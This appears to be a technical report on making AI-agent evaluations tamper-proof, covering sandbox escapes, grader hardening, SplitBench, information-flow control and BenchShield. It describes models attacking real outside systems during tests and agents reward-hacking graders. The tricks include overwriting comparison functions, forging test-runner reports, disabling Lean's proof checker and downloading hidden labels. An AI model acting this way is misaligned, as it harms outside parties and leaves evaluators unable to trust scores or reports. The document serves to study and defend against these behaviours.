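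A script like this finds an open connection, but not a flaw that takes skill to exploit. Anthropic therefore also asks its partners to have the tested model look for a way out before the evaluation starts. This search should be closely supervised and run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found that models had used several configuration mistakes, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox software to reach something outside. Wrong settings may therefore be a more common problem than flaws in the software.

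The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse by giving Mythos 5 a reason to dismiss what it saw, but it doesn't fully explain what the model did. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It revised this explanation in September, after finding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs one at a time, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Making the evidence clearer in the original run didn't stop the attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

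Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Anthropic now requires prompts to list the permitted targets and actions. It also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still applies even if a claim that the sandbox is closed turns out to be false.

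Evaluators can also watch for breaches during a run, but a monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A log of outgoing connections would have shown the traffic to PyPI regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably detected the behaviour in its tests.

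At least two of the incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before an evaluation that each task can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline.

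## Can the verdict be decided out of the model's reach?

A separate verifier runs outside the container the agent altered, but it still has to run the agent's code. In Harbor's version, that code runs in the same container as the hidden tests and expected answers.

### Clean containers with the answers inside

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much a clean container achieves on its own. For each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, they ran the reference solution, recorded where it changed files, and afterwards copied only those locations into a fresh verifier container. They then ran a hacker-fixer loop, like the one Zhong and colleagues had used before, for up to 15 rounds. The hacker was a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but it could read the verifier's code. The fixer could change the tests or the list of files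 to copy. Each repair had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions and let a fresh solver succeed.

The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, passed these tasks by cheating, and how often its honest attempts passed.

| State of the tasks | Attacker without help | Attacker given published exploits | Attacker reading the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
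| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Clean container | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The clean container stopped most of the published exploits but barely hindered an attacker that could read the verifier. The loop helped more, though with diminishing returns. That attacker's success rate was 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The rate stayed higher on two other collections of tasks, at 81.1% for KernelBench and 74.2% for SETA's automatically generated terminal tasks. In some of these successes, the attacker may have just copied the expected answers, which a verifier's files often contain. The container still helped, because the same loop without it left the rate at 92.8%.

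One task shows why the repairs took so many rounds. The agent has to fix a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. At first, the verifier copied the whole project folder, so the agent's own test files could replace the real ones. The fixer then limited the copy to one source file. But the tests have to load that file, so the submitted code runs inside the test program. The tests used a function from another library to compare results, and the submission could disable it. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the next attack overwrote it. Later attacks made up answers, skipped tests or ended the program early.

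Opus 5 failed in all three attempts after the last repair, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, using attacks collected beforehand. The loop worked here, but each repair removed only one thing the submission could reach, and a submission can reach almost everything within a shared program.

### What contest organisers learned

Programming contests had this problem long before evaluations of AI agents did. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes how the International Olympiad in Informatics has tested solutions since 2010. The contestant writes a few functions, and the organisers combine them with a small grader into one program. In the paper's example, the solution has to guess a secret number with at most 20 questions. The grader stores the number and counts the questions. Because the solution and the grader share memory, the solution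 can save a copy of the grader's data, ask a question and then restore the copy, which returns the count to its earlier value.

Organisers gave the grader's internal functions obscure names and had it write a secret string at the start of its output, which a forged result would lack. Some contestants still cheated successfully. BenchJack later defeated a similar defence in Terminal-Bench, which put random markers around the test output. Mareš considers it impossible to maintain a proper boundary between a grader and a solution running in the same process, and recommends checking the answers outside the sandbox after the solution has stopped. If a task needs the two to interact, as the guessing game does, the grader can run as a separate process and exchange messages with the solution. Trusted and untrusted code should communicate only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

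Forišek's earlier survey, *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, describes a contestant's program that replaced the tool the judging system used to compare outputs. An agent that replaces a download utility in Terminal-Bench exploits the same fault. Forišek advises making a contest system's design public and, ideally, keeping restricted material off the machine that runs the submission.

### Stepped slices in SplitBench

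Houlamy and colleagues follow both pieces of advice in SplitBench. They know of no earlier scientific publication on testing coding agents whose framework runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another. The ABS task shows how this works.

When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the files in the interpreter's repository with the originals and records which ones changed, up to a limit on their number and size. It ignores Go test files and leftover compiled files, so it does not collect tests that the agent rewrote. It also does not collect system tools that the agent replaced, because they are outside the repository. The program that collects the files has to read material the agent controls, and the agent might craft a file to attack it. The program therefore runs without a network connection and executes nothing from the workspace, and SplitBench itself checks the result.

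SplitBench then copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the task's original image and builds the interpreter. The build step receives no test inputs. Mareš explains that a submission can instruct the compiler to include any file the compiler can read, so the finished program can also access any secret that is visible during the build.

The original Go test keeps its inputs, expected values and comparisons in one file, next to the agent's code. The converted test separates them. A trusted component on the evaluator's side holds all 109 inputs with their expected results. It splits the inputs into four groups and sends each group, without the expected results, to a fresh environment. A small program in that environment, the adapter, passes each expression to the interpreter and reports the type and value of the result. For the input `"abcdef"[::2]`, it should report a string with the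 value `"ace"`. The adapter holds no expected values and doesn't decide whether a result is correct.

The reply must fit a fixed format that lists the permitted fields and limits the size of each. It can't change which group of tests it is matched to, because SplitBench started the environment and sent the group there itself. The trusted component then applies the rules of the original test. If a result is a string, it must equal the expected string. If it is an error, its message must begin with the expected text. For example, `"abcdef"[::0]` should produce an error because the step can't be zero. Any other result fails, as does a reply with too few or too many results. SplitBench also stores every reply, so anyone with the hidden data can recompute the verdict later.

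If the agent's code takes over this environment completely, it can replace the adapter and send any message. A message that all tests passed has no effect, though, because the trusted side accepts only values. To pass, the code has to return `"ace"` for an input it first receives during grading, in an environment that has no network and that SplitBench destroys afterwards.

### The Rewardkit Worker and MirrorCode

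Harbor's developers took a similar step in October 2026, when they proposed adding the Rewardkit Worker to *Reward Kit*, Harbor's package for writing graders. According to Houlamy and colleagues, a grader can use the Worker to run submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the verifier container, so that the code doesn't report its own result. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it.

With the Worker, the file containing `"ace"` would still be in the container that runs the interpreter, protected by file permissions. *Multi-step SWE* relies on a similar arrangement, which is sound as long as the permissions are right and the submission can't exploit a kernel bug. The task's test cases also share one container, so one case may be able to affect the next, as in polyglot-c-py. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust, and a grader that accepts the submitted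 program's own success code, for example, still fails open. SplitBench imposes its separation on every task, which requires rewriting how each one is graded. The Worker requires less rewriting, so more benchmarks will probably use it.

MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its behaviour, is closer to SplitBench. Its grader compares outputs outside the containers that run the agents' code. This design suits a task in which the correct output is whatever the original program produces. Most existing benchmarks have tests of many other kinds, and someone has to take each test apart to move the verdict out of the model's reach.

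### Converting two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues gave that work to Claude Opus 5.5. One copy of the model converted a task and another reviewed the conversion by looking for ways to break it, and they repeated this until the reviewer approved. The researchers attempted all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE and converted 180. The median cost was about $10 per task at public prices, excluding the coordinating agents and some later corrections. The reviewer found something to fix in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67, so a single pass without review would not have been safe.

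The conversion worked for 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89. The table lists the reasons for the 22 exclusions.

| Reason | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Task needs special privileges or system folders | 5 |
| Task sets a speed target | 4 |
| Result is a running process | 3 |
| Result lies outside any folder that could be declared in advance | 2 |
| Task too large for the format or the test machine | 5 |
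| Reference solution fails the original tests | 2 |
| The converting model's safeguards stopped the work | 1 |

The first four reasons follow from the design. Like Harbor's separate verifier, SplitBench receives only copied files, so a server that the agent left running doesn't carry over. It also relies on nothing inside the environment that runs the submission, including any clock there, so it can't support speed targets. Many computer-use and browser benchmarks, such as OSWorld, would be as hard to convert as the server tasks because success often depends on the state of a running system.

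To check whether the converted tasks give the same verdicts as the originals, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt them honestly, then ran both graders on the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, it had run test files that the agent had changed or added, while SplitBench ran the original versions. In the last, the submission behaved differently from one run to the next.

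This figure slightly overstates the agreement because it leaves out seven submissions that SplitBench rejected when two conversions wrongly disallowed a type of file link. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower it to 98.2%. The comparison also omits five tasks whose original tests check something that copied files don't preserve. Even so, the agents passed about as many tasks under either grader. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times with the originals, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench.

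The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading, tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, including one that deleted a vulnerable file it was supposed to repair. SplitBench accepted none, but that result is much less informative, because the team admitted a conversion only after it had rejected every attack written for it.

Most of the DeepSWE conversions are also less strict than the ABS example suggests. Besides testing the new feature, a DeepSWE task usually runs regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, to check that everything else still works. Converting each one would have been a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 conversions accept the report of the project's own test runner for these tests. The agent's code can forge that report, so an agent could add the feature, break something else and hide the damage. It can't pass by forgery alone, because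 SplitBench still judges the new feature by its values.

### Attacks on the converted tasks

An attacker that nobody has already filtered out is a better test of the design. Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict on each task without solving it. The model made one attempt per task with only a general description of SplitBench, and another with the adapter and all the grading code, but not the hidden data. Anthropic's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 completed attempts (75%) when the attacker could read the grading code, and 117 of 139 (84%) when it had only the description.

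That leaves 64 passes. Two agents classified each one separately and disagreed about only one.

| Cause of the pass | General description only | With the grading code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

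The zero in the last row covers only attempts to fool the grading through a submission. The instructions ruled out escaping the container, gaining extra privileges and attacking the network components, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped the attacker. The team reviewed that part of the system separately. The result for grading is good, but the attacker had only one attempt per task, so the experiment doesn't show how many tasks it could exploit with repeated attempts.

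Here, 25% of informed attacks passed, compared with the 63.1% that Zeng and colleagues report. SplitBench is probably harder to fool, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure by how much. Both teams used Terminal-Bench tasks and attackers that could read the grading code, but the attackers were different models, and more than half of SplitBench's tasks came from DeepSWE. Zeng and colleagues' attacker could also read any answers in the verifier's source, while SplitBench's attacker never saw the hidden data.

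A smaller experiment on the original graders gives more direct evidence. The safeguards stopped most of those attempts, but 96 finished, and 71 of them passed the original graders. Houlamy and colleagues regraded the 71 with SplitBench, which rejected 55. Most of the 55 relied on planted files, altered tests or a test program that the submission had taken over. The other 16 passed both graders because of weak tests or public answers.

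### What remains when the verdict is secure

Weak tests remain weak after the separation because SplitBench applies each task's original conditions unchanged. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens (the units of text a language model reads) in a dataset. Its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so one attacker submitted a file with every number below ten million. In a DeepSWE task, the agent must turn a geometric index into data that a program can store and read back later. The tests do both steps in one process, so a submission passed by returning a reference to the object in memory, which would be useless once the program closed.

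At least 34 of the 180 tasks have such a weakness. The original graders accepted 40 of the 47 submissions that exploited one, and rejected the other seven for unrelated reasons. The author has to repair the tests, by requiring an exact number in the first case and reading the data back in a new process in the second.

Knowing the conditions makes weak tests easier to exploit. Weak tests let through 10% of the completed attempts by the attacker with the general description and 20% of those by the attacker with the grading code. Keeping grading code private would slow some attackers down, but attackers found a weakness without the code in 14 attempts, and publishing it lets other people find and report weak tests.

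SplitBench cannot detect whether an agent computed a correct result or remembered or looked up the published value. Houlamy and colleagues treat the 12 passes obtained from published values as outside the scope of their design, which is reasonable when judging the framework. But for anyone who relies on the score, these passes are as false as the others, and the remedy is to test with unpublished inputs.

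In the three faked implementations, the submission returned the right results without doing the work. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, so that code can take over the adapter. In one case, the task was to make a library reject headers that contain line breaks. The submission left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that checked for a line break and reported a rejection. In another, the task was to add rolling statistics to a data library, and the submission passed the calls to pandas, another library that already has them. In the third, the submission wrote the whole reply itself, because the expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, could be worked out from the task and the grading code.

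The original graders rejected all three submissions, but only because the attackers had written them for SplitBench's adapter. The submissions exploit a limit of judging by values, which is that the trusted side receives the values but can't check how the code produced them. This would rarely matter in the ABS task, because code that gives the right value for every unseen expression effectively implements the feature. It matters when there are only a few possible outcomes, such as "accepted" and "rejected", or when the task requires a particular method. More varied inputs help when there are few outcomes, but someone has to read the code to check the method.

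In one of the two conversion errors, the converted task failed to grade the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, a comment in the chess task's grading code gave the expected move, and the attacker read it. SplitBench assumes that attackers can read this code, so the answer should not have been in it. The reviewing model had approved both conversions. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful reader would have noticed both mistakes, and they advise having a person review every conversion unless a benchmark runs an attack campaign like theirs.

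They also suggest reviewing how each submission was produced, since the code behind the faked implementations is visible in both the transcripts and the stored files. A monitor could flag suspected fakes, but they would leave the decision to a person, because the agent writes part of the transcript and could mislead the monitor. This keeps the automatic verdict independent of the agent's account, but a flagged fake still counts as a pass until someone reviews it.

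## Can information-flow control audit an evaluation?

SplitBench protects the verdict by changing how it grades each task. An evaluator who keeps an existing grader needs another way to check whether the answers can reach the agent and whether anything besides the submission can influence the verdict. Information-flow control is a set of computer security techniques for answering such questions. It labels data by secrecy or trust and checks where the data can go, even through a series of steps that each look harmless.

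### Confinement and labels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they don't stop it from passing on the data it was given, and the customer would usually never find out. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

A grader that runs submitted code is in the customer's position. In the ABS task, the grader passes the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` to an interpreter that the agent has modified, and the interpreter could save the expression for a later run. Lampson's list of possible leaks includes writing to a file the program's owner can read, opening and closing a shared file to signal one bit at a time, and slowing the machine by an amount another program can measure. OpenAI's agents did not need subtle methods,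 because they could leave files for one another in the package mirror.

The list also includes the bill. The program's owner has to receive it, and the program can encode the customer's data in it. Lampson noted that a restricted format reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but removing it entirely takes much more work. A test score is a similar channel, because the evaluator has to release it for the test to be useful.

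Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, left out channels such as the load on the machine and gave the rest a mathematical form. Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and a relation → states which classes may flow into which. Data computed from classes *A* and *B* belongs to *A* ⊕ *B*, the lowest class that both may flow into. If a program computes a value from inputs in classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and stores it in a place of class *B*, the flow is secure only if

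*A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*

The classes form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. The relation is transitive, so a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure. A tool can therefore check steps one at a time instead of examining every possible path.

A program can reveal data without copying it. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* was 1 beforehand, anyone who reads *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. Denning calls this an implicit flow. A harness would have an implicit flow if it created an empty folder in the agent's workspace only for tests that expect an error. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) describes how a compiler can check a program's flows before it runs, and so prove that its public results don't depend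 on confidential input.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) uses similar labels for trust. Its best-known policy, now called the Biba model, lets a program read only data at its own level of trust or above, and change only data at its own level or below. A looser policy, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted data it has read. A variant useful for audits blocks nothing and only records how far untrusted data may have corrupted each file.

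The table gives both kinds of label for the ABS task. The secrecy labels are Houlamy and colleagues' three classes. Evaluation-only data may enter the environment that runs the submission, but hidden data may not.

| Part of the task | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and original source code | Public | Trusted |
| Expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, once sent for testing | Evaluation-only | Trusted |
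| Expected value `"ace"` | Hidden | Trusted |
| The agent's patch | Public | Untrusted |
| Value returned by the patched interpreter | Evaluation-only | Untrusted |
| Verdict, before release | Hidden | Untrusted |

The last two rows follow from the others. The returned value depends on the expression and the patch, so it is as secret as the expression and as untrusted as the patch. Because the verdict also depends on `"ace"`, it is hidden.

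### Two conditions for an evaluation

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define security in terms of noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Formally, deleting the first group's actions from any sequence of actions must not change the output the second group sees after the sequence. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

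Applied to an evaluation, noninterference gives two conditions. With the public task fixed, changing the answer key must not change what the agent sees before it submits. For any two keys and any sequence of agent actions,

view(task, key₁, actions) = view(task, key₂, actions)

The actions have to be the same on both sides because a model may act differently from one run to the next even if nothing has leaked.

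In the ABS task, replacing `"ace"` with `"xyz"` in the hidden tests should not change any file, log or error message that the agent can see. The agent may still work out `"ace"` from the instruction. Goguen and Meseguer's approach doesn't cover what someone infers from information they are allowed to see, and that inference is the ability an evaluation measures.

An evaluator can check this condition by setting up the task twice with different keys, replaying the same commands and comparing the output. This would reveal a setup script that copies the tests into the workspace. It would miss an answer in a later commit in the version history or a solution on the web, because changing the key doesn't change those copies. The evaluator therefore has to treat the answer as secret wherever it is stored.

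The second condition is that the verdict may depend on the agent only through the declared submission:

if submission(run₁) = submission(run₂), then verdict(key, run₁) = verdict(key, run₂)

Goguen and Meseguer call this kind of policy "channel control" because it lets two groups communicate only through one named channel. An evaluator can test whether the policy holds by grading the same submission in the environment the agent left behind and in a clean one. If the agent replaced a download tool that the grader uses, the verdicts may differ. They may also differ because a test is unreliable, so the evaluator should repeat each grading a few times.

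### Why a score needs exceptions

Strict noninterference would rule out any useful test score, because a score has to depend on both the quality of the submission and the hidden answers. The Biba model would not let a trusted grader read an untrusted submission. The low-water mark policy would allow this, but the grader would then become untrusted.

Real systems therefore permit exceptions. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) describes the two that an evaluation needs. Declassification makes secret information less secret, and endorsement treats information as more trustworthy than the data that influenced it. When SplitBench compares the returned value with `"ace"` and reports a pass, it declassifies one fact about the expected value and endorses one fact about the agent's code.

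An exception to the rules should be narrow. Goguen and Meseguer object to exempting a "trusted process" and prefer to state exactly what each part may do. A grader, for example, should be allowed to send the operator one pass or fail for each submission and nothing else, because exempting it as "trusted" would be too broad.

Robust declassification is one of two further rules that limit how an attacker can exploit the exceptions. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives a one-line violation, `p := u * s`, where *p* is public, *s* is secret and the attacker controls *u*. The attacker learns nothing if *u* is 0 but learns the whole secret if *u* is 1.

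A harness that shows the agent the expected value for each failed test has the same flaw, because the agent can choose which answers to see by choosing which tests to fail. A plain pass or fail also breaks the rule, since an agent that submits a guess learns whether it was right. The operator can avoid this by withholding verdicts from the agent, or limit it by restricting how many the agent receives.

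Transparent endorsement forbids endorsing information that its supplier could not have seen. KernelBench broke this rule when it accepted a correct result that a submission had found in leftover memory, because the agent that wrote the submission had never seen that result. Zheng and colleagues report a similar case in which an agent had to write a program for grading mathematics answers. When the verifier ran the program, it looked up the expected verdict in the verifier's memory and returned it. Keeping the expected verdicts out of the process that runs the submission would have prevented this.

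### How BenchShield models an evaluation

BenchShield applies these ideas to whole benchmarks. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setup, the agent's work, handoff of the submission, grading, collection of the score, and release of results. For each phase, it records who can see or change what.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the rules as a finite model in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps, and used a program to explore its states. A safe configuration must never reach a forbidden state, such as one in which the agent can see the hidden tests. At least one honest run must be able to finish, since a model that forbade everything would also be safe. When the researchers switch on a known weakness, the program should find steps that exploit it. These checks show that the rules work together as intended, but not that any real container follows them.

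The model has seven dimensions of integrity.

| Dimension | What violates it |
|---|---|
| Observation integrity | Protected information reaches the agent |
| Authority integrity | The agent's influence reaches files or programs that belong to the grader |
| Handoff integrity | The agent's material reaches grading outside the declared submission |
| Reward provenance | The harness reads the score from a source outside the grader's control |
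| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result leads to a pass |
| Release and reset | Protected or leftover data reaches a log, feedback or a later run |
| Semantic adequacy | The grader accepts work that doesn't meet the task's intent |

Observation integrity corresponds to the first condition above, and the next three dimensions together correspond to the second. BenchShield checks the first six dimensions by taint analysis, which marks data from a chosen source and follows everything it can affect. BenchShield marks four sources: the agent's influence, protected information, failures, and state left over from earlier runs. The table's right-hand column describes the sinks, the places that a given mark must not reach.

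BenchShield's static check runs before any agent does. It reads the task's files and the sandbox settings and builds a graph of resources, programs and the operations that connect them. It then spreads the marks along the graph, keeping track of the phase, because copying hidden tests into the agent's container is a leak while the agent is working but not after it has stopped.

Some facts, such as whether a setup file contains an answer, aren't visible in the structure of the files. Language models read the files and add these facts to the graph. The models can't delete anything BenchShield found by ordinary code analysis, so a model's mistake can cause a false alarm but can't hide a path the analysis found.

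A path in the graph shows what an agent could do, so BenchShield also records the run to find out what the agent did. It breaks the agent's commands down into the files and network addresses they use, and it doesn't assume a command is harmless just because it can't interpret it. Separate model reviewers handle questions of meaning, and their findings can affect the verdict but can't alter the record of events.

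Each run gets one of four verdicts, reported separately from its score:

- *Checked* means that the run stayed within the rules and the necessary evidence is complete.
- *VectorExposed* means that the task offers a way to cheat, but nothing shows that the agent used it.
- *AgentViolation* means that the agent used or attempted a forbidden route.
- *Inconclusive* means that evidence is missing or contradictory, or that BenchShield doesn't support the setup.

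Since attempts count, an *AgentViolation* doesn't necessarily mean that the score is wrong.

### A proof that disabled its checker

One of BenchShield's main examples is a Terminal-Bench 3 task in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small component called the kernel does the final check. The agent submitted source code that turned off this check and then offered an invalid term as the proof. The verifier ran in a separate environment, applied the submitted changes, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave full marks.

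The run satisfies the second condition as stated, because the same submission would get the same verdict in any clean environment. But the permitted channel was too wide, because the file that the agent was allowed to submit included the kernel's settings, which belong to the grader. BenchShield's taint analysis follows the agent's influence through that file into the rebuild and reports violations of authority and handoff integrity. It reports no problem with reward provenance, since the real grader produced the score.

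Banning that setting would stop this exploit, but Zheng and colleagues argue for repairing the boundary instead. The evaluator could, for example, extract the finished proof and check it with a separate copy of the kernel, under settings that the submission can't change. The submission would then supply only a proof, which is all the grader has to endorse.

The same run also shows why a record of events is useful. The agent had earlier tried to edit files saved from a previous build, then abandoned the attempt. Those edits never entered the submission, so they can't explain the score.

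### Labels copied from the web

The other main example is the telecom task in which an honest agent and one that downloaded the hidden labels both got full marks. BenchShield describes the task in a short file that marks the labels as forbidden and the billing records as permitted. It allows network access except to the published copy of the labels, and it names the file of matched customers as the only submission. It also has a reviewer check whether the agent inferred the matches from the records or copied them.

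The reviewer is necessary because the submission doesn't show where its answers came from. In both runs, the file has the right name and format and arrives by the permitted route. Even a perfect comparison with the labels can't show whether the model inferred the correct answers or copied them. The record of the run shows a download from the forbidden address, which is the evidence of copying.

BenchShield would therefore label the honest run *VectorExposed* and the other run *AgentViolation*. These labels are more useful than a warning about the task alone, because the evaluator can keep the honest result while repairing the task.

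### The 456 labelled runs

To test BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 runs with labels checked by people. They drew the runs from more than 31,000 public ones on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, and required each to have a complete record of the task's files, the agent's actions and the grading. Three annotators independently reviewed every run, and the team settled their disagreements.

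The paper reports reward hacking in 314 of the runs (69%) and cites this as confirming the scale of the problem. The figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the collection includes exploits that people deliberately elicited, and 383 of the runs come from checks by Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers, whose reviewers use an agent told to cheat. The runs are better evidence of how exploits work once an agent has found one.

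Agents typically did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Scanning the starting files can show that an exploit is possible but not whether an agent used it, and checking the final answer may show neither.

Many exploits also combined several weaknesses. In 110 episodes, the weakness that let the agent in differed from the one that produced the result, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses belonged to different dimensions. Most often, an agent gained control of a trusted file and then used it to supply a false score. This supports Denning's point that controls on immediate access can miss longer paths.

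### Finding weaknesses before a run

Zheng and colleagues gave BenchShield and BenchJack the same task files and the same model, Claude Opus 5. They ran each tool five times and counted a route as found if any run found it. The table shows how often each tool reported every dimension involved in a known exploit, and how often it also named the channel the agent used.

| Benchmark | All dimensions: BenchJack | All dimensions: BenchShield | Exact channel: BenchJack | Exact channel: BenchShield |
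|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

On average, a single run of BenchShield found all the dimensions in 66–95% of cases, and a single run of BenchJack did so in 19–94%. An evaluator who wants the higher figures has to pay for five runs. BenchShield costs less per run, at $2.05 per task on Terminal-Bench 3 compared with $5.91 for BenchJack.

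The comparison probably favours BenchShield somewhat. It uses BenchShield's dimensions, so the researchers had to translate BenchJack's findings into them. A finding such as "the agent and the grader share a container" received no credit without a specific path to the score. The researchers also switched off BenchJack's ability to write and test exploits, which it uses to confirm that a weakness is real.

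More importantly, the table measures recall, the share of known routes that a tool finds, but not false alarms. A tool that reported all the dimensions for every task would score 100% in the middle columns. BenchShield also leads at naming the channel, which is harder to do by chance, but it still misses more than half on Terminal-Bench 3. Evaluators can use it to decide where to look, but shouldn't treat a task with no findings as safe.

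### Telling use from opportunity

To test run-time evidence, the researchers selected 60 tasks where the static check couldn't attribute the exploit to the agent. They planned three runs of each task: the reference solution, a live agent guided towards an honest solution, and a replay of a recorded exploit. Limitations in the original tasks made 36 of the 180 runs impossible. BenchShield's verdicts on the other 144 were as follows.

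| Type of run | *Checked* | *VectorExposed* | *AgentViolation* | *Inconclusive* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, weakness available | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs (87.5%) and was right about 121 of those (96%). If the inconclusive runs count as failures, it was right about 84% of all 144. It never labelled an exploit *Checked*, which would be the most harmful error. But it labelled three honest runs *AgentViolation*, so a person should review that verdict before an evaluator publishes it. The replayed exploits were already known, and an agent that knew about the monitoring might cheat in a way that is harder to detect.

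Zheng and colleagues compare the 96% with 36% for a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the score. This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 36% comes from a separate sample of 40 runs, and the model only had to answer yes or no, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. If the transcripts merely lacked the necessary information, the model should have scored about that too. Its much lower score suggests that it judged by different criteria from the annotators, perhaps by ignoring failed attempts or objecting to permitted shortcuts. Reviewers in other studies did much better with transcripts, including on ImpossibleBench.

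The records contain facts that a transcript lacks, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. Checking the recorded events against the rules takes less than two minutes and needs no model, so an evaluator could do it for every submission. The full audit, which uses model reviewers, costs $5–10 per run.

### Leaks in data-science notebooks

Taint analysis can also find leaks in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists combine code, results and notes. A data scientist usually trains a model on one part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. If the notebook fills in missing values with the average of the whole dataset before splitting it, the training data will contain information about the test data, and the test score may be too high.

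A static analyser can detect this mistake without running the notebook. It marks the test rows as a source and the training step as a sink, then follows the data through variables and library functions. If the mark reaches the training step, the notebook breaks a version of the first condition, because changing the test data would change what the model learns.

Notebooks are easier to analyse than agent evaluations. All the code is available in advance, most of it calls well-known libraries, and the leaks are usually accidental. An agent writes new commands during the run and may look for a path that the analyser doesn't cover. BenchShield's static check can therefore examine only the environment, and BenchShield needs the record of the run to check what the agent did.

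Some leaks are hard to trace, even in a notebook. An analyst may repeatedly check the test score and adjust the model. Each adjustment carries a little information from the test data into the model, but part of the path is through the analyst's thinking. A tool that analyses the notebook can at most warn that it uses the same test data repeatedly.

### Flow control for agents in use

Most current work on information flow in agents protects agents that people use, such as an email assistant, from prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. According to *SPA* (2026), one such defence, FIDES, gives the agent's context a secrecy label and a trust label, which combine the labels of everything the agent has read. Before each tool call, FIDES checks these labels and those of the data that the call would use. A policy could, for example, stop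 the assistant from making payments after it has read a stranger's email.

FIDES in effect applies MITRE's low-water mark policy to a language model and has the same drawback. MITRE's report calls the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program that reads one untrusted file can lose access to things it needs and can't recover without starting again. Researchers who work on agents call this problem over-tainting. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy in which the agent gets a named variable in place of the data, so the system can track the data without exposing the agent to it.

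CaMeL builds a system on that idea. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as a date or an address from untrusted documents. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the value against a policy before any tool uses it. A malicious email can't add a step to the program, though it can still supply a false address.

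Both systems assume that the agent is on the user's side and that the danger comes from incoming data. In an evaluation, the agent itself is untrusted, and so is everything it produces from the start, so the evaluator would learn nothing from watching its trust label fall. Having the tested model write the plan wouldn't help either, because the model could plan to cheat.

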